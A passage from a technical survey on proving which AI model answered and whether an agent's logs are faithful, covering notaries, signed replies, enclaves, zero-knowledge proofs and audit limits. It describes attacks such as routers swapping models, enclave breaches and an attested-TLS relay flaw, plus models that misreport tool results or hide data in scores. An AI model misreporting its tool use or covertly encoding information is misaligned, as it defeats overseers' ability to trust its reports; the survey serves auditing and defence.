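Most of the evidence that some services break this assumption concerns resellers. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) summarises an audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to be compatible with a model's official API. The auditors, led by a different Zhang from DECO's, found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. The services' performance differed from that of the official models by up to 47.21%. The auditors also checked the services' identity by fingerprinting, which infers from a service's answers which model probably wrote them, and 45.83% of the endpoints tested failed.

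These figures point to a strength of web proofs. If the notary confirms that the session was with the official provider's domain, the reader can rule out an unofficial reseller at that address. The figures don't show that the large AI companies swap models on their own customers.

Fingerprinting has limits as evidence. According to Guan, the audit found services that passed the identity check but still behaved differently from the official model. Another method, model equality testing, compares the distribution of a service's answers with that of a reference copy. Both methods estimate what a service usually runs, so an insurer asking about a single reply would still not know whether the provider ran something different that time.

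### When a router stands in between

Many companies call models through a router, such as OpenRouter, which offers many providers' models under one account. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, puts OpenRouter's volume at roughly 25 trillion tokens a day.

A routed call involves two TLS sessions. The customer sends a request to the router in the first, and the router decrypts it, adds its own API key for the provider, and sends a new request in the second. A notary who witnesses the first session sees the router's certificate and can confirm only what the router returned. The router might have used a cheaper model, changed the prompt or edited the reply, and none of this would affect the proof. Li and colleagues point out that the router's customers can't detect these things either.

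Their design, TrustedARI, makes the customer and the router act together as one TLS client, much as the prover and the verifier do in DECO:

1. The two carry out the handshake with the provider jointly. The customer receives the secrets that protect the handshake messages, so it can check the provider's certificate itself.

2. They fill in a template for the request. The customer supplies the prompt and the router supplies the API key, and neither learns the content or length of the other's part. Each holds a share of the key that encrypts the result.

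3. When the encrypted reply arrives, the router hands over its share of the key for that direction. Only the customer can read the reply.

4. The customer tells the router how many tokens the provider counted, and proves in zero knowledge that this number appears in the reply. The router can then charge for the call without having read it.

The provider doesn't have to change anything. Li and colleagues report that assembling the request privately adds 0.19 seconds and 0.58 MB per call. They say this is 1.36% of the communication, which implies a total of about 43 MB, so the large uploads of joint-key designs remain.

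TrustedARI protects the heater company from a dishonest router, but the insurer is worried that the company itself may be dishonest. The design assumes that the customer and the router both follow the protocol, although each may try to learn the other's secrets or change the bill in its own favour. As in any joint-key session, an outsider such as the insurer would have to trust that the two did not collude. The design also assumes that providers are honest, so the outsider would have to trust the provider about which model it used.

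### Replies that the provider signs

A provider that is willing to change its software can sign its replies. The reader then no longer needs a notary for the session with the provider.

Guan proposes AEX, an extension for existing model APIs, which works like this for an ordinary reply:

1. The client adds a field to its request that asks for a signature, along with a random number.

2. The signer, called the issuer, puts the request into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter, and computes its hash together with the random number.

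3. The issuer hashes the reply in the same way, signs a statement that links the two hashes, and attaches it to the reply.

For replies that arrive in pieces, AEX uses a chain of hashes. The chain starts from the hash of the request, and each new value combines the previous one with the hash of the next piece:

chain_i = SHA-256(chain_(i−1) ‖ H_i)

Here H_i is the hash of the i-th piece and its position. Removing, adding or reordering a piece changes the final value, which the issuer has signed. An intermediary that legitimately alters a request or reply, for example to remove personal details, can add its own signed receipt for the change.

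The client decides whether the signature covers the whole request or only certain fields. It can leave some out because gateways often add harmless ones, such as a tracking number. But a client under suspicion could misuse this choice. If the heater company had asked the provider to cover only the model-name field, it could later show the insurer any prompt, and the hash would still match. A reader should therefore check that the signature also covers the messages.

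Guan states that AEX doesn't prove that the provider added no hidden prompt, that a particular set of weights produced the reply, or that the reply is true. If the issuer is dishonest, the signature shows only that this issuer signed. The issuer's identity also matters, because a signature from a router or the operator's own gateway would add no evidence about the model provider. Guan has built a prototype and tested it on simulated services, and the proposal still depends on providers adopting it.

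Flores (2026), in *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register*, proposes a scheme modelled on email, where receivers detect forged senders by checking a signature and a published list of authorised servers. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the body that sets internet standards, and it expires in February 2027 unless renewed. A provider would attach to each reply a "seal", a signature over the exact bytes of the reply, the model's name, the time, a random identifier chosen by the client and a hash of the request.

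The provider also needs an entry in a public register, listing its servers, its signing keys and the models it may serve. The entry shows whether the provider seals every reply, and a record under the provider's domain confirms this policy. If the provider has promised to seal every reply, a missing seal is a warning sign. The reader has to trust the provider and, to some extent, whoever publishes the register.

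The hash of the request is meant to stop an intermediary from replacing the customer's question, getting an honestly sealed answer to the new one, and passing that answer back. It covers the whole body of the request, which suits a suspicious insurer better than AEX's choice of fields. But for the insurer to check the hash, the company would have to reveal the entire body, including its system prompt. The API key could stay hidden if it is sent in a header.

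Flores states that a seal is no evidence that the named model did the computation, because a provider can sign a false name. But the customer then has a lasting record of the false statement, which the provider can't deny having made. Flores also recommends that providers name the exact version of a model. Providers often use a general name and change the model behind it, so a seal with such a name shows only that one of those versions answered.

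### Receipts for tokens

Billing gives customers a reason to want evidence even without a lawsuit. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who authorises two calls to one model. The agent's software could make a third call, the router could use a cheaper model and charge for the better one, and the provider could overstate the number of tokens. A router could also bill the same genuine receipt twice and leave out another, which nobody could detect by checking each receipt on its own.

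In the TokenProv protocol, the customer first signs a statement that sets out the permitted models and providers and a spending limit. When a call passes from the agent's software to the router, or from the router to the provider, both sides sign the handover. The provider then issues a receipt with the usage and the charge. An auditor matches accepted calls to receipts one to one and recalculates the bill. Unlike TrustedARI, TokenProv accounts for the possibility that the agent's software, the router or the provider is corrupted.

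Providers must change much more here than in AIRP. They must sign each call they accept, issue receipts and register their models in advance. In the simplest version, the reader still relies on the provider's signature to know which model ran. For stronger evidence, the provider can run the model in an enclave or supply a cryptographic proof that ties the usage to a run of the registered model. The auditor can judge only the records that someone has kept and submitted.

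In tests with five models, signed receipts took 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, and the system handled between 94.4% and 107.4% of its normal volume. Du and colleagues also tried 1,600 fraudulent submissions with valid signatures, and the auditor rejected all of them.

### Running the model in an enclave

The provider can run the model inside an enclave, which gives the client evidence about the computation in place of the provider's word. The client checks the enclave's report before sending a prompt. Miller reports that several smaller companies, including Phala and NEAR AI, already sell this as "private inference", and that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing the approach.

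The report has to cover the model as well as the software, because the same program can serve many models. In TokenProv's enclave version, the report includes a hash of the deployment's registered description. For each call, the enclave then signs a record of the input and output, so an auditor can later check the evidence for that particular reply.

The provider must move its serving software onto protected machines and publish enough of the code for others to inspect. The reader trusts the chip makers and whoever reviewed the code. Physical attacks are a concern here, as they are for enclaves that act as witnesses. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's documentation for its H100 chips states that their protected mode is not meant to stop sophisticated physical attacks.

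Software has caused more trouble in practice. Miller describes two incidents from November 2026. At Phala, intruders got in through a monitoring dashboard, and the server they reached was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave. At NEAR AI, the enclave was in use, but the program inside it had an unprotected control route for updating the model's weights. An attacker reached that route through a second bug and ran malicious code.

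The NEAR AI case is more troubling for someone who wants to know which model answered. A report on the approved software can be genuine even while an intruder's code runs inside that software. A route for loading new weights could also let the model change after the hardware has signed its report.

Careful reviewers might have found the problem. A company called teemoon had come close in August, when it noted that the control routes needed no password, but it missed the two steps that the attacker used. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these services depend on, from 2025. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, missed a separate flaw that would let Venice, a reseller, read answers meant only for the customer. An insurer would be unlikely to do better, so in practice it would depend on a small community of experts.

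### The flaw in attested TLS

A client also needs to know that its connection ends inside the enclave described in the report. Attested TLS is meant to ensure this by sending the report as part of the connection. A flaw in a widely used form of attested TLS was added to the public CVE catalogue in March 2026 as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

The affected designs send the report during the handshake and tie it to the connection by including a value such as a random number from the client or the server's public key. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) analysed seven such methods with ProVerif, a tool for checking security protocols, and proved all of them insecure. An attacker can make the client accept a report from a different machine, without physical access to the genuine machine.

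*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* explains how this can happen when the report certifies a long-term key. Suppose an attacker steals the key that the enclave uses to identify itself. The attacker starts a new connection with the client, chooses a fresh secret for the key exchange, and signs the handshake with the stolen key. The genuine enclave's report still applies because it certifies that key. The client sees a valid certificate and a valid report, but the attacker holds the session keys. The attacker can then read everything while forwarding the request to the real service and returning its answer, so the service appears to work normally.

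The immediate damage is to privacy, but the greater danger for a log is that someone in this position could also alter the reply or have another model write it.

Sardar and colleagues first notified an affected vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI and Edgeless Systems, which make enclave software, published warnings about their products. In July 2026, the developers of one proposed standard withdrew it. The researchers list Meta's private AI processing as using one of the seven methods. They doubt that a report sent during the handshake can ever be tied firmly enough to the traffic that follows.

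TLSLatch, the remedy in *Session Attestation*, has the enclave produce a report attesting to the key share that the server uses in the current connection. An attacker who has stolen the long-term key can't use that report without knowing the secret behind the key share. The client's software sends its request only after verifying the report. The provider installs TLSLatch on its protected machine without changing its applications or certificates, but clients must install it too.

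### Proving the computation itself

A zero-knowledge proof of inference does not rely on hardware. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights. With each reply, it sends a proof that a model with those weights produced the reply, without revealing anything about the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two examples of deception that this would expose: a routing service that secretly uses a cheaper model, and an attacker who tampers with the reply.

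Until recently, these proofs were too slow to consider for a commercial model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that they take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described them as thousands of times slower than running the model, and infeasible for large models.

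Two systems have since made that view outdated. The start-up Attestable published early results in August, which noze examined in detail. Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve in November. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) and *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) report its measurements. The Attestable and FlashProve teams each used a single H100.

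| | Attestable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token |
| Maximum context | 16,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Proving speed | 53 tokens per second for one long sequence, 77 for four shorter ones | 17 tokens per second for one request, 111 for a batch of 24 |
| Size of proof | 4.35 to 7.92 MiB | 18.78 MB |
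| Time to check | 0.16 to 0.65 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof of the same Llama model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At its best speed, FlashProve would take about nine seconds for 1,000 tokens.

Attestable's longer context is valuable for AI agents, whose requests can be long. A 20 KB prompt, roughly 5,000 tokens of English, is far beyond FlashProve's limit. But FlashProve is much easier for outsiders to inspect. Its code is public, and its developers wrote machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. noze found that, as of 12 August, Attestable had not named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat its tests.

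Pogorelec notes that FlashProve's developers don't promise that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code all match, and the program that produces the proofs hasn't been formally verified. Attestable rounds the numbers in its largest calculations to 8-bit integers, and FlashProve's tests used a 4-bit version of the model's weights. A provider that normally runs a more precise version would have to serve the less precise one for these proofs to cover its actual replies.

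Proving every reply with FlashProve would take 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. TokenProv lets the provider avoid this by committing to the details of a run in its receipt and producing the proof only if an auditor asks. In a test with eight calls, deferring the proof reduced the delay from 1.20 seconds to under 9 milliseconds. At FlashProve's speed for a single request, a reply within its limit would take about a minute to prove. An insurer could therefore get a proof weeks after the fire, as long as the provider had made the commitment at the time of the run and kept the data.

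The proof identifies the weights by their commitment, but the provider still chooses the model name published with that commitment. Others have the weights of an open model such as Maverick and can in principle check the name. A secret model's name becomes informative when outsiders test the model. Constantin mentions that independent evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that they are testing the model the provider serves. If an evaluator had found that a certain model often overlooks safety warnings, the insurer could then tell whether that model had advised the shopper.

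## Linking retrieved data to the model's request and reply

A notarised download shows that the agency's server sent the recall notice, but not that the model read it, because the operator's software handles the text between the two sessions. That software may strip page formatting or cut a long document to fit. It could also change "fire risk" to "none", or leave the notice out.

Notarising the call to the model as well doesn't by itself prove that the model received the retrieved data. In Primus Labs' *Verifiable AI Agent Execution*, an agent produces a web proof for every API call that a policy requires, including the call to the model. A verifier then checks that the agent made the calls in the right order and that the results comply with the policy. If the policy requires the agent to look up a price before it trades, the agent could look up the real price and then give the model a different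 one, and the calls would still be in the right order. To catch this, the verifier also has to compare the price in the model's request with the price the server sent.

### Comparing the two calls

Suppose a notary witnessed both of the company's sessions, and the agency's JSON notice gave "fire risk" for the shopper's H2 and "none" for the H3. The company gives the insurer both attestations and reveals the relevant parts of the transcripts. The insurer checks the notary's signatures and then makes four comparisons:

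| The insurer takes | and compares it with | A mismatch means that |
|---|---|---|
| The server's name and the web address in the first session | The agency's domain and the address of its notice | The company fetched something else |
| The notice in the agency's reply | The notice in the request to the model provider | The company's software changed the notice |
| The server's name in the second session | The provider's domain | Someone else answered the request |
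| The reply in the second session | The reply in the company's log | The company rewrote the answer |

If the company had changed "fire risk" to "none" between the two sessions, both attestations would still be valid, but the second comparison would show that the notices differ. The notary doesn't have to know that the sessions are related, because the insurer does the comparing.

The two texts can differ even when the log is accurate. Requests to model APIs are usually in JSON, and JSON text placed inside another JSON document gets a backslash before every quotation mark. An assistant that reads ordinary web pages will often remove menus and formatting. The insurer therefore has to know exactly how the company's software converts a notice, so that it can repeat the conversion and compare the results.

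It also has to see what surrounds the notice in the request, since a hidden instruction could tell the model to disregard it.

A provider's signature on its replies, as Guan proposes, could replace the notary in the second session. But Guan's record begins with the request the client sent and doesn't cover how the client assembled it, so the insurer would still have to make the second comparison.

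### Declaring the conversion in advance

In VET, which Grigor and colleagues at Oxford published in December 2025, the operator declares how it converts data before anyone relies on the agent. It does so in an Agent Identity Document (AID), which has an entry for the model, called the core, and one for each tool. If the agent reaches a component through a web API and uses web proofs, the entry contains:

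- the server's domain
- the hashes of two functions, Inject and Parse
- the notary's public key
- the version of the web-proof software

The agent's ID is the hash of the whole document, so an operator that changes the model, the notary or one of the functions gets a different ID.

Inject turns text into a web request, and Parse turns a web response back into text. Both are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, so a reader who has the functions can repeat what the operator's software did. In the heater case, the assistant would first ask the model what to do, then fetch the notice, then ask the model again. With all three sessions notarised, the insurer could follow the data like this:

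1. Parse_core, applied to the model's first reply, gives the model's instruction to look up the H2. Call it x.

2. Inject_tool(x) gives a request for the notice. It must match the request in the notarised session with the agency.

3. Parse_tool, applied to the agency's response, gives the text of the notice, r.

4. The insurer adds r to the conversation so far, which gives h. Inject_core(h) must match the second request to the model provider.

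5. Parse_core, applied to the provider's second reply, gives the answer. It must match the one in the log.

Step 4 compares the notice with the model's request. Step 2 shows that the model chose what to look up, which the two-call version did not show. Without step 2, the company could have picked a harmless notice itself and logged the choice as the model's.

Grigor and colleagues have the verifier check three things for a single call: that the attestation is valid for the named domain, that the request and response fit the declared functions, and that the claimed output matches the text extracted from the response. They describe the check between calls only briefly, as confirming that "the reconstructed transcript is consistent". The link between the notice and the model depends on that check, so anyone who implements VET has to work out its details.

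A hash commits the company to a function without showing what the function does. An Inject function that always replaced "fire risk" with "none" would pass every check if the company had declared it in advance. So someone the insurer trusts has to read the functions, just as someone has to read a hidden prompt.

The shopper's question is also harder to verify than the notice. It came through the company's own website, so no outside server can confirm it, and the insurer would have to ask the shopper.

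### The composition theorem and its premises

In VET's threat model, a malicious operator can change anything that passes through its machine and can delay or withhold outputs, but cannot corrupt the outside services.

Grigor and colleagues call an output authentic if it appears in a valid execution trace of the declared agent, either as text or as the input to a tool. The output must come from an actual run of the agent, not a plausible trace written afterwards. They want a scheme in which the verifier accepts every honest output (completeness) and a malicious operator has only a negligible chance of getting an inauthentic one accepted (soundness).

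Their theorem builds this scheme out of separate proofs for the core and the tools. If the proof system for each component is complete and sound against a certain class of attackers, then the combined scheme is complete and sound against

Adv_A = Adv_core ∩ Adv_1 ∩ … ∩ Adv_n

Here Adv_core is the class of attackers that the core's proof system can withstand, and Adv_1 to Adv_n are the classes for the n tools. The symbol ∩ means that an attacker must belong to all of these classes.

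To prove this, suppose the verifier accepts an inauthentic output. The transcripts of the calls fit together, so at least one call must have a false proof, which contradicts the soundness of that component's proof system. The chances of forgery add up over the calls. If an attacker could forge each proof with a probability of one in a trillion, the chance of at least one forgery in a thousand calls would be at most one in a billion.

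The combined scheme is only as strong as its weakest component. Suppose the company uses a different notary for each server and bribes only the one for the agency's server. It can then invent a notice and give it to the real model. The proofs for the model's calls would all be genuine, but the model's answer would rest on a false notice.

The theorem also assumes an honest-but-curious notary and honest APIs, and therefore that the provider ran the named model. It requires that neither collude with the operator and that both the notary and the server keep their signing keys secret. It does not rule out an operator withholding some traces or reusing an old one.

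### How much VET slows a model down

Grigor and colleagues tested VET with TLSNotary's joint-key mode on a rented Google server with four virtual processors. Each new message was 500 bytes and each reply was 1 KB. Every request resends the earlier conversation, so requests grow each round.

The first design ran a whole conversation through one long TLS session. Setting up a session for six messages took about 9.8 seconds, and six was effectively the limit. The second design used a new session for each message. While the model answers one message, the operator's software prepares larger sessions for the next ones. This reduced the initial setup to about 1.5 seconds and allowed 32 rounds.

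| Model | Direct call | First notarised call | 32nd notarised call | Slowdown at the 32nd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 5.34 s | 8.86 s | 1.93× |
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 3.30 s | 7.30 s | 3.35× |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 2.46 s | 6.61 s | 3.67× |
| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.59 s | 6.03 s | 6.70× |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.33 s | 5.94 s | 7.89× |

By the 32nd round, notarisation added 4.3 to 5.2 seconds for every model, so the relative slowdown was largest for the fastest models. The paper's abstract gives the overhead as "typically under 3×", which is true of all the first calls but only of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the 32nd round. Over a 32-round session with Claude Haiku 4.5, a message took 4.20 seconds on average, 2.3 times as long as a direct call. The table may slightly overstate the slowdown at the 32nd round, because the direct times come from a single short message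 and a direct call with a long history would probably take somewhat longer.

The size limits are a more serious problem than the few extra seconds, which would hardly bother someone asking about a space heater. The public notary in the tests accepted 4 KB of requests and 16 KB of responses per session, so a conversation like this one would have become too large for it after three rounds. The notaries that Grigor and colleagues ran themselves accepted 64 KB in each direction, but the conversation in the 32nd request already took up about 47 KB of that.

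About 16,000 tokens of English text fit in 64 KB. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepts up to 200,000 tokens, or roughly 800 KB, and an agent that reads long documents or code can use much of that. An 800 KB request in joint-key mode would need about 8 GB of upload, according to the formula in TLSNotary's FAQ.

The test setup also kept upload times short, because the connection to the notary carried about 5 gigabits per second. By the same formula, a session with 64 KB in each direction needs about 670 MB of upload. That takes about one second at 5 gigabits per second and nearly a minute at 100 megabits per second. TLSNotary's newer proxy mode would avoid most of this upload, but the reader would then also have to trust the network path between the notary and the provider.

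Grigor and colleagues suggest that agents could keep requests short by periodically summarising older parts of the conversation, as many already do. But later requests would then contain the summary instead of the notice. If a model wrote the summary, the insurer would also need a proof of that call and would have to check whether the summary still mentioned the fire risk.

Running the notary in an Intel enclave made little difference to speed. The average 32-round session took 152.0 seconds instead of 136.1, an increase of about 12%, and the average message took 4.70 seconds instead of 4.20.

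### Enclave proxies and a trading agent

VET also allows an enclave proxy, in which an enclave relays the request and signs a record of the exchange. Across the five models, this took at most about 20% longer than a direct call. Because the enclave has access to the plaintext, Grigor and colleagues recommend it mainly for public data.

VeriTrade, an agent that manages a cryptocurrency portfolio, combines the two methods. It fetches prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket through an enclave proxy. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decides what to trade. The call to Claude contains an API key and may contain secret prompts, so a web proof covers it. VeriTrade trades on the CoW Swap exchange and publishes the trace with each decision, so anyone can check it.

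A decision took 5.80 seconds on average over 20 runs, and 4.20 seconds when the model call also went through an enclave proxy. The difference hardly matters for an agent that trades only periodically, so choosing the slower, more private method seems reasonable.

VeriTrade shows why the intersection in the theorem matters. Its price data depends on an Intel enclave. An operator who extracted the enclave's signing key, as Chuang and colleagues did with other Intel servers, could sign false prices. The model would then base its decision on those prices, and the decision would still be properly notarised.

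The program inside an enclave proxy can also alter what it relays. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes an enclave for services that route requests to model providers. The enclave replaces the customer's credential with the router's and passes on only approved headers, but leaves the body of the request and the reply unchanged. If its program rewrote the content, the signed report would show only that this program had run, and no longer that the provider had received the customer's exact request.

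Enclaves of this kind add little delay. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) reports a test in which an enclave in Amazon's cloud carried 30 live requests to a model API. Checking the enclave's report and setting up the encrypted session each took under 5 milliseconds in 95% of cases, while the typical request took about 3.3 seconds.

### A proof of the operator's program, with no witness

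An operator could also prove that its program processed the data correctly, so the reader doesn't have to repeat the conversion. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose BAID, which does this with a zkVM, software that runs an ordinary program and produces a zero-knowledge proof that it ran correctly. A commitment to the program's code is part of the agent's identity and is recorded on a blockchain, so the operator can't switch to different code unnoticed.

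For each response from a website or a model API, the program inside the zkVM does the following:

1. It checks the server's certificate.

2. It derives the session keys from the handshake.

3. It decrypts the response and checks its tag.

4. It hashes the decrypted data and checks the hash against a public commitment.

5. It processes the data as the agent's code prescribes.

Each turn's proof also verifies the previous turn's proof. An operator who left out a turn in the middle or swapped two turns could not produce a valid proof for the next turn. In VET, the reader has to check that the calls fit together, whereas BAID's proof would include this check and could keep the data hidden.

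BAID has no witness in the TLS session. The client records the transcript and gives the program the session keys. Lin and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the machine running the agent, and conclude that even this attacker can't fabricate a server's response without breaking TLS.

This conclusion is wrong, because a client that holds the session keys can forge its own transcript without breaking the encryption. The heater company could complete a real handshake with the agency, then write the notice itself, and the notice would pass all of these checks.

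BAID's proof can therefore show that the declared program processed a particular notice, but it cannot rule out that the operator wrote the notice. The same is true of the model's reply, which also reaches the program through a session that only the operator took part in.

BAID is also slow for a conversation. On an Apple M1 computer with 16 GB of memory, proving took about 38 to 40 seconds per turn, while the program itself ran in under 20 milliseconds. Verifying took 43 to 93 milliseconds. The proof grew by about 250 KB with each turn and reached 1.2 MB at the third, although according to the paper's appendix, its size should stay constant.

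### Receipts from the operator's own software

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) addresses a different kind of false record, in which the model misreports what its tools returned. For example, the model may tell the user there were five emails when the tool found three, or claim to have used a tool it never called.

In Basu's system, NabaOS, the agent's software, not the model, runs each tool and creates a receipt for every call. The receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of its input and output, the number of results and a few key facts. The software signs it with a secret key that the model doesn't have. The model labels each claim in its answer as taken directly from a tool, inferred, or based on something else, and names the receipt that supports it. The software then compares the claims with the receipts.

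Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated answers in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Two thirds of the answers contained a planted error. NabaOS caught 91% of the errors, including 94.2% of invented tool calls and 87.6% of wrong counts, and wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers. The checks took about 12 milliseconds per answer. Because the errors were planted systematically, the rates could differ for errors that models make on their own.

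Basu argues that receipts suit interactive assistants better than zero-knowledge proofs of the model's computation, because the proofs take minutes per query and a model can run correctly and still give a false answer. Both reasons still apply. Even FlashProve is too slow for a live conversation, and if the model in the heater case misread the fire warning, a proof would only confirm that the model had produced the wrong answer. A check against the receipt might have caught the mistake before the shopper saw the answer.

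But the receipts require trust in whoever runs the agent's software. In the heater case, the company runs it and holds the signing key, so it could create a receipt for any notice it liked. The signature is an HMAC, so checking it requires the same key as making it. If the company gave the insurer the key, the insurer could check the signatures but couldn't tell an original receipt from one the company wrote after the fire. Receipts therefore protect an honest operator and its users from an unreliable model, but an outsider can't rely on them to guard against a dishonest operator.

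### Fetching and answering inside one enclave

Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026), in *πCreds*, put the download and the model in the same enclave, with one signed report for both. The purpose is to let people prove things about private data that need some judgement. In their example, Alice's purchases show that she knows a lot about espresso machines, and she wants a review site to know this without seeing what she bought. The process has four steps:

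1. Alice's software checks the enclave's report, which covers the program, the model and the prompt.

2. It encrypts Alice's login details for the shopping site so that only the enclave can read them. The site must be on an approved list.

3. The enclave fetches the purchases over TLS, puts them into fixed gaps in the prompt and runs the model.

4. The enclave signs a credential that contains the prompt, the model's answer and a description of the sources, and attaches its report.

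No outside program handles the data between the download and the model, so the reader doesn't have to compare two transcripts. The credential also contains the prompt, which anyone can read. If the heater company's assistant had worked this way, the insurer could have seen the instructions that VET lets the company hide.

The reader has to trust the enclave for everything, including where the data came from. The prototype ran on Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100. In that setup, Google signs the report instead of Intel, and Google's build service certifies that the program matches its published source code. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that a reputable data centre keeps physical attackers out. They note that if an enclave were compromised even for a moment, any false credential it issued would remain valid afterwards.

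They also tested how easily someone could influence the answer through the data source. They used records of real Amazon purchases and had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, score each shopper's knowledge of electronics on a ten-point scale. They measured its error against the nearest of the scores given by three stronger models. The error averaged 0.45 points. It rose to 1.24 when they added $20 worth of well-chosen purchases to a typical history of $550, and to 1.75 when they added $100 worth. In such an attack, each purchase would be genuine and the enclave would process it correctly.

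Breckenridge and colleagues also use πCreds for secret software. An enclave runs a model that reviews the code and certifies its findings for a particular hash, without publishing the code. In a demonstration with a deliberately flawed web server, the model found an exposed API key and a weakness in how the server handled database queries. An outsider could learn something about a secret Inject function from a review like this, but would have to rely on the model's ability to spot a well-disguised change.

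### When the operator runs the model itself

πCreds requires a model that can run inside the enclave, so a company that calls another firm's API cannot use it as it stands. A company that runs an open model on its own servers can. In that case, however, there is no session with an outside provider for a notary to witness, and the company can make its own model server send anything.

The evidence then has to come from the computation. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, lists three ways to verify the computation: zero-knowledge proofs, enclaves, and an "optimistic" method that accepts a result unless someone proves it wrong within a set period.

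VET can support this with a different entry for the core. The AID could specify an enclave for the model and keep the web proof for the agency's notice. Grigor and colleagues estimate that running a model in an enclave takes up to 30% longer than running it normally. The insurer would still have to check that the notice in the enclave's input matches the one in the notarised download, unless the enclave fetched the notice itself.

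The enclave would also have to be somewhere the company can't physically tamper with it. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem. The heater notice and a short prompt would fit within FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, though many web pages would not. The insurer would compare the notarised notice with the input the proof covers.

The optimistic method requires someone to run the model again and get the same result. This is difficult because language models usually generate text partly at random, and small differences between machines can also change an answer. The checker also needs the model's weights and the full prompt, so the company would have to disclose both to at least one outsider.

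One advantage of self-hosting is that the reader no longer has to trust a provider's claim about which model answered. If the company used a well-known open model, the insurer could compare the hash of the weights in the enclave report or proof with the hash of the public weights.

The company could also have trained an open model to play down recalls, declared the altered model's hash honestly and passed every check. In a related test of hidden training, Breckenridge and colleagues trained a model that rated shoppers to reveal their gender through the last digit of the score. When the scores had to stay within five points of the honest ones, an observer could recover the gender only 55 to 65% of the time. They expect that a model could hide more in free text, which is what a heater company's assistant writes. An insurer faced with an unfamiliar hash would need access to the model itself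 to see how it answers questions about other recalled products.

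## What a dishonest operator can still leave out

The log in the heater case could pass every check so far and still mislead the insurer, because the company chose which sessions the notary would witness and which attestations to keep. Passing those checks means that an independent notary witnessed both sessions, the notice in the model's request matches the one the agency sent, and the reply in the log matches the one the provider returned.

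Web proofs can show that a log is authentic, meaning that each exchange in it took place, but not that it is complete, meaning that it contains every relevant exchange. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) takes this distinction from an international auditing standard, which separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the record contains every event).

### Why no proof shows that nothing is missing

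In VET, the framework by Grigor and colleagues, an output counts as authentic if at least one valid run contains it, regardless of how many other runs there were. They also define a stronger property, host-independent autonomy, which covers every run and rules out significant covert influence by the operator through suppression or timing, but they state that VET does not achieve it.

A web proof has the same limit because it is evidence about one witnessed session. If the company fetches a second notice without a notary, that session has no attestation, and the first session's attestation is the same as if the second had never happened.

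Zhao proves a general version of this for an audited party that can leave actions out of its records but can't invent any. An operator whose log contains only notarised sessions is in roughly that position. In the heater case, the argument goes like this:

1. In one possible history, the company fetched a single notice, which reported no recall.

2. In another, it also fetched a second notice a minute later, without a notary, and this one announced a recall.

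3. The insurer receives the same attestations in both histories, so any rule for judging them gives the same verdict in both.

4. A rule that called the log complete would be wrong about the second history. A rule that called it incomplete would be wrong about the first. The only safe verdict is that the attestations don't settle the question.

Signing the log or chaining its entries together doesn't reveal a session that was never logged, because the signatures and hashes cover only the recorded entries. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications planted in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

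Completeness is much easier to disprove than to prove. If the agency's server records showed the second lookup, that one entry would refute the company's claim of completeness, however many valid attestations the company had.

### Misleading with genuine proofs

Published work names five things that an operator can do without forging anything:

| What the operator does | In the heater case |
|---|---|
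| Shows only favourable runs | The company shows ten conversations in which its assistant warned about a recall, and omits this one |
| Repeats a request until the reply suits | The company wants to avoid refunds, so it asks the model again and again until it says the heater is safe |
| Presents an old proof as current | The company shows a notice from the spring, before the agency added this heater |
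| Delays or withholds results | The company keeps back the proof of a recall until the deadline for claims has passed |
| Acts on something other than the proved reply | The model says to unplug the heater, and the company's website tells the shopper to keep using it |

Grigor and colleagues acknowledge most of this. The malicious host they consider can cherry-pick, delay or withhold results, and their guarantees apply "only to results that are eventually delivered". They also say the scheme "lacks freshness guarantees", so an operator could replay old proofs or present stale outputs.

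A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so an operator can repeat a request to try to get the wanted answer. If the model gives that answer one time in 20, an operator who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.95^20), and one who asks 50 times has a 92% chance. VET defines the model as a probabilistic function, so even a rare answer is an authentic output. The proof correctly shows that the model gave this reply, but the insurer will probably take it for the model's usual advice.

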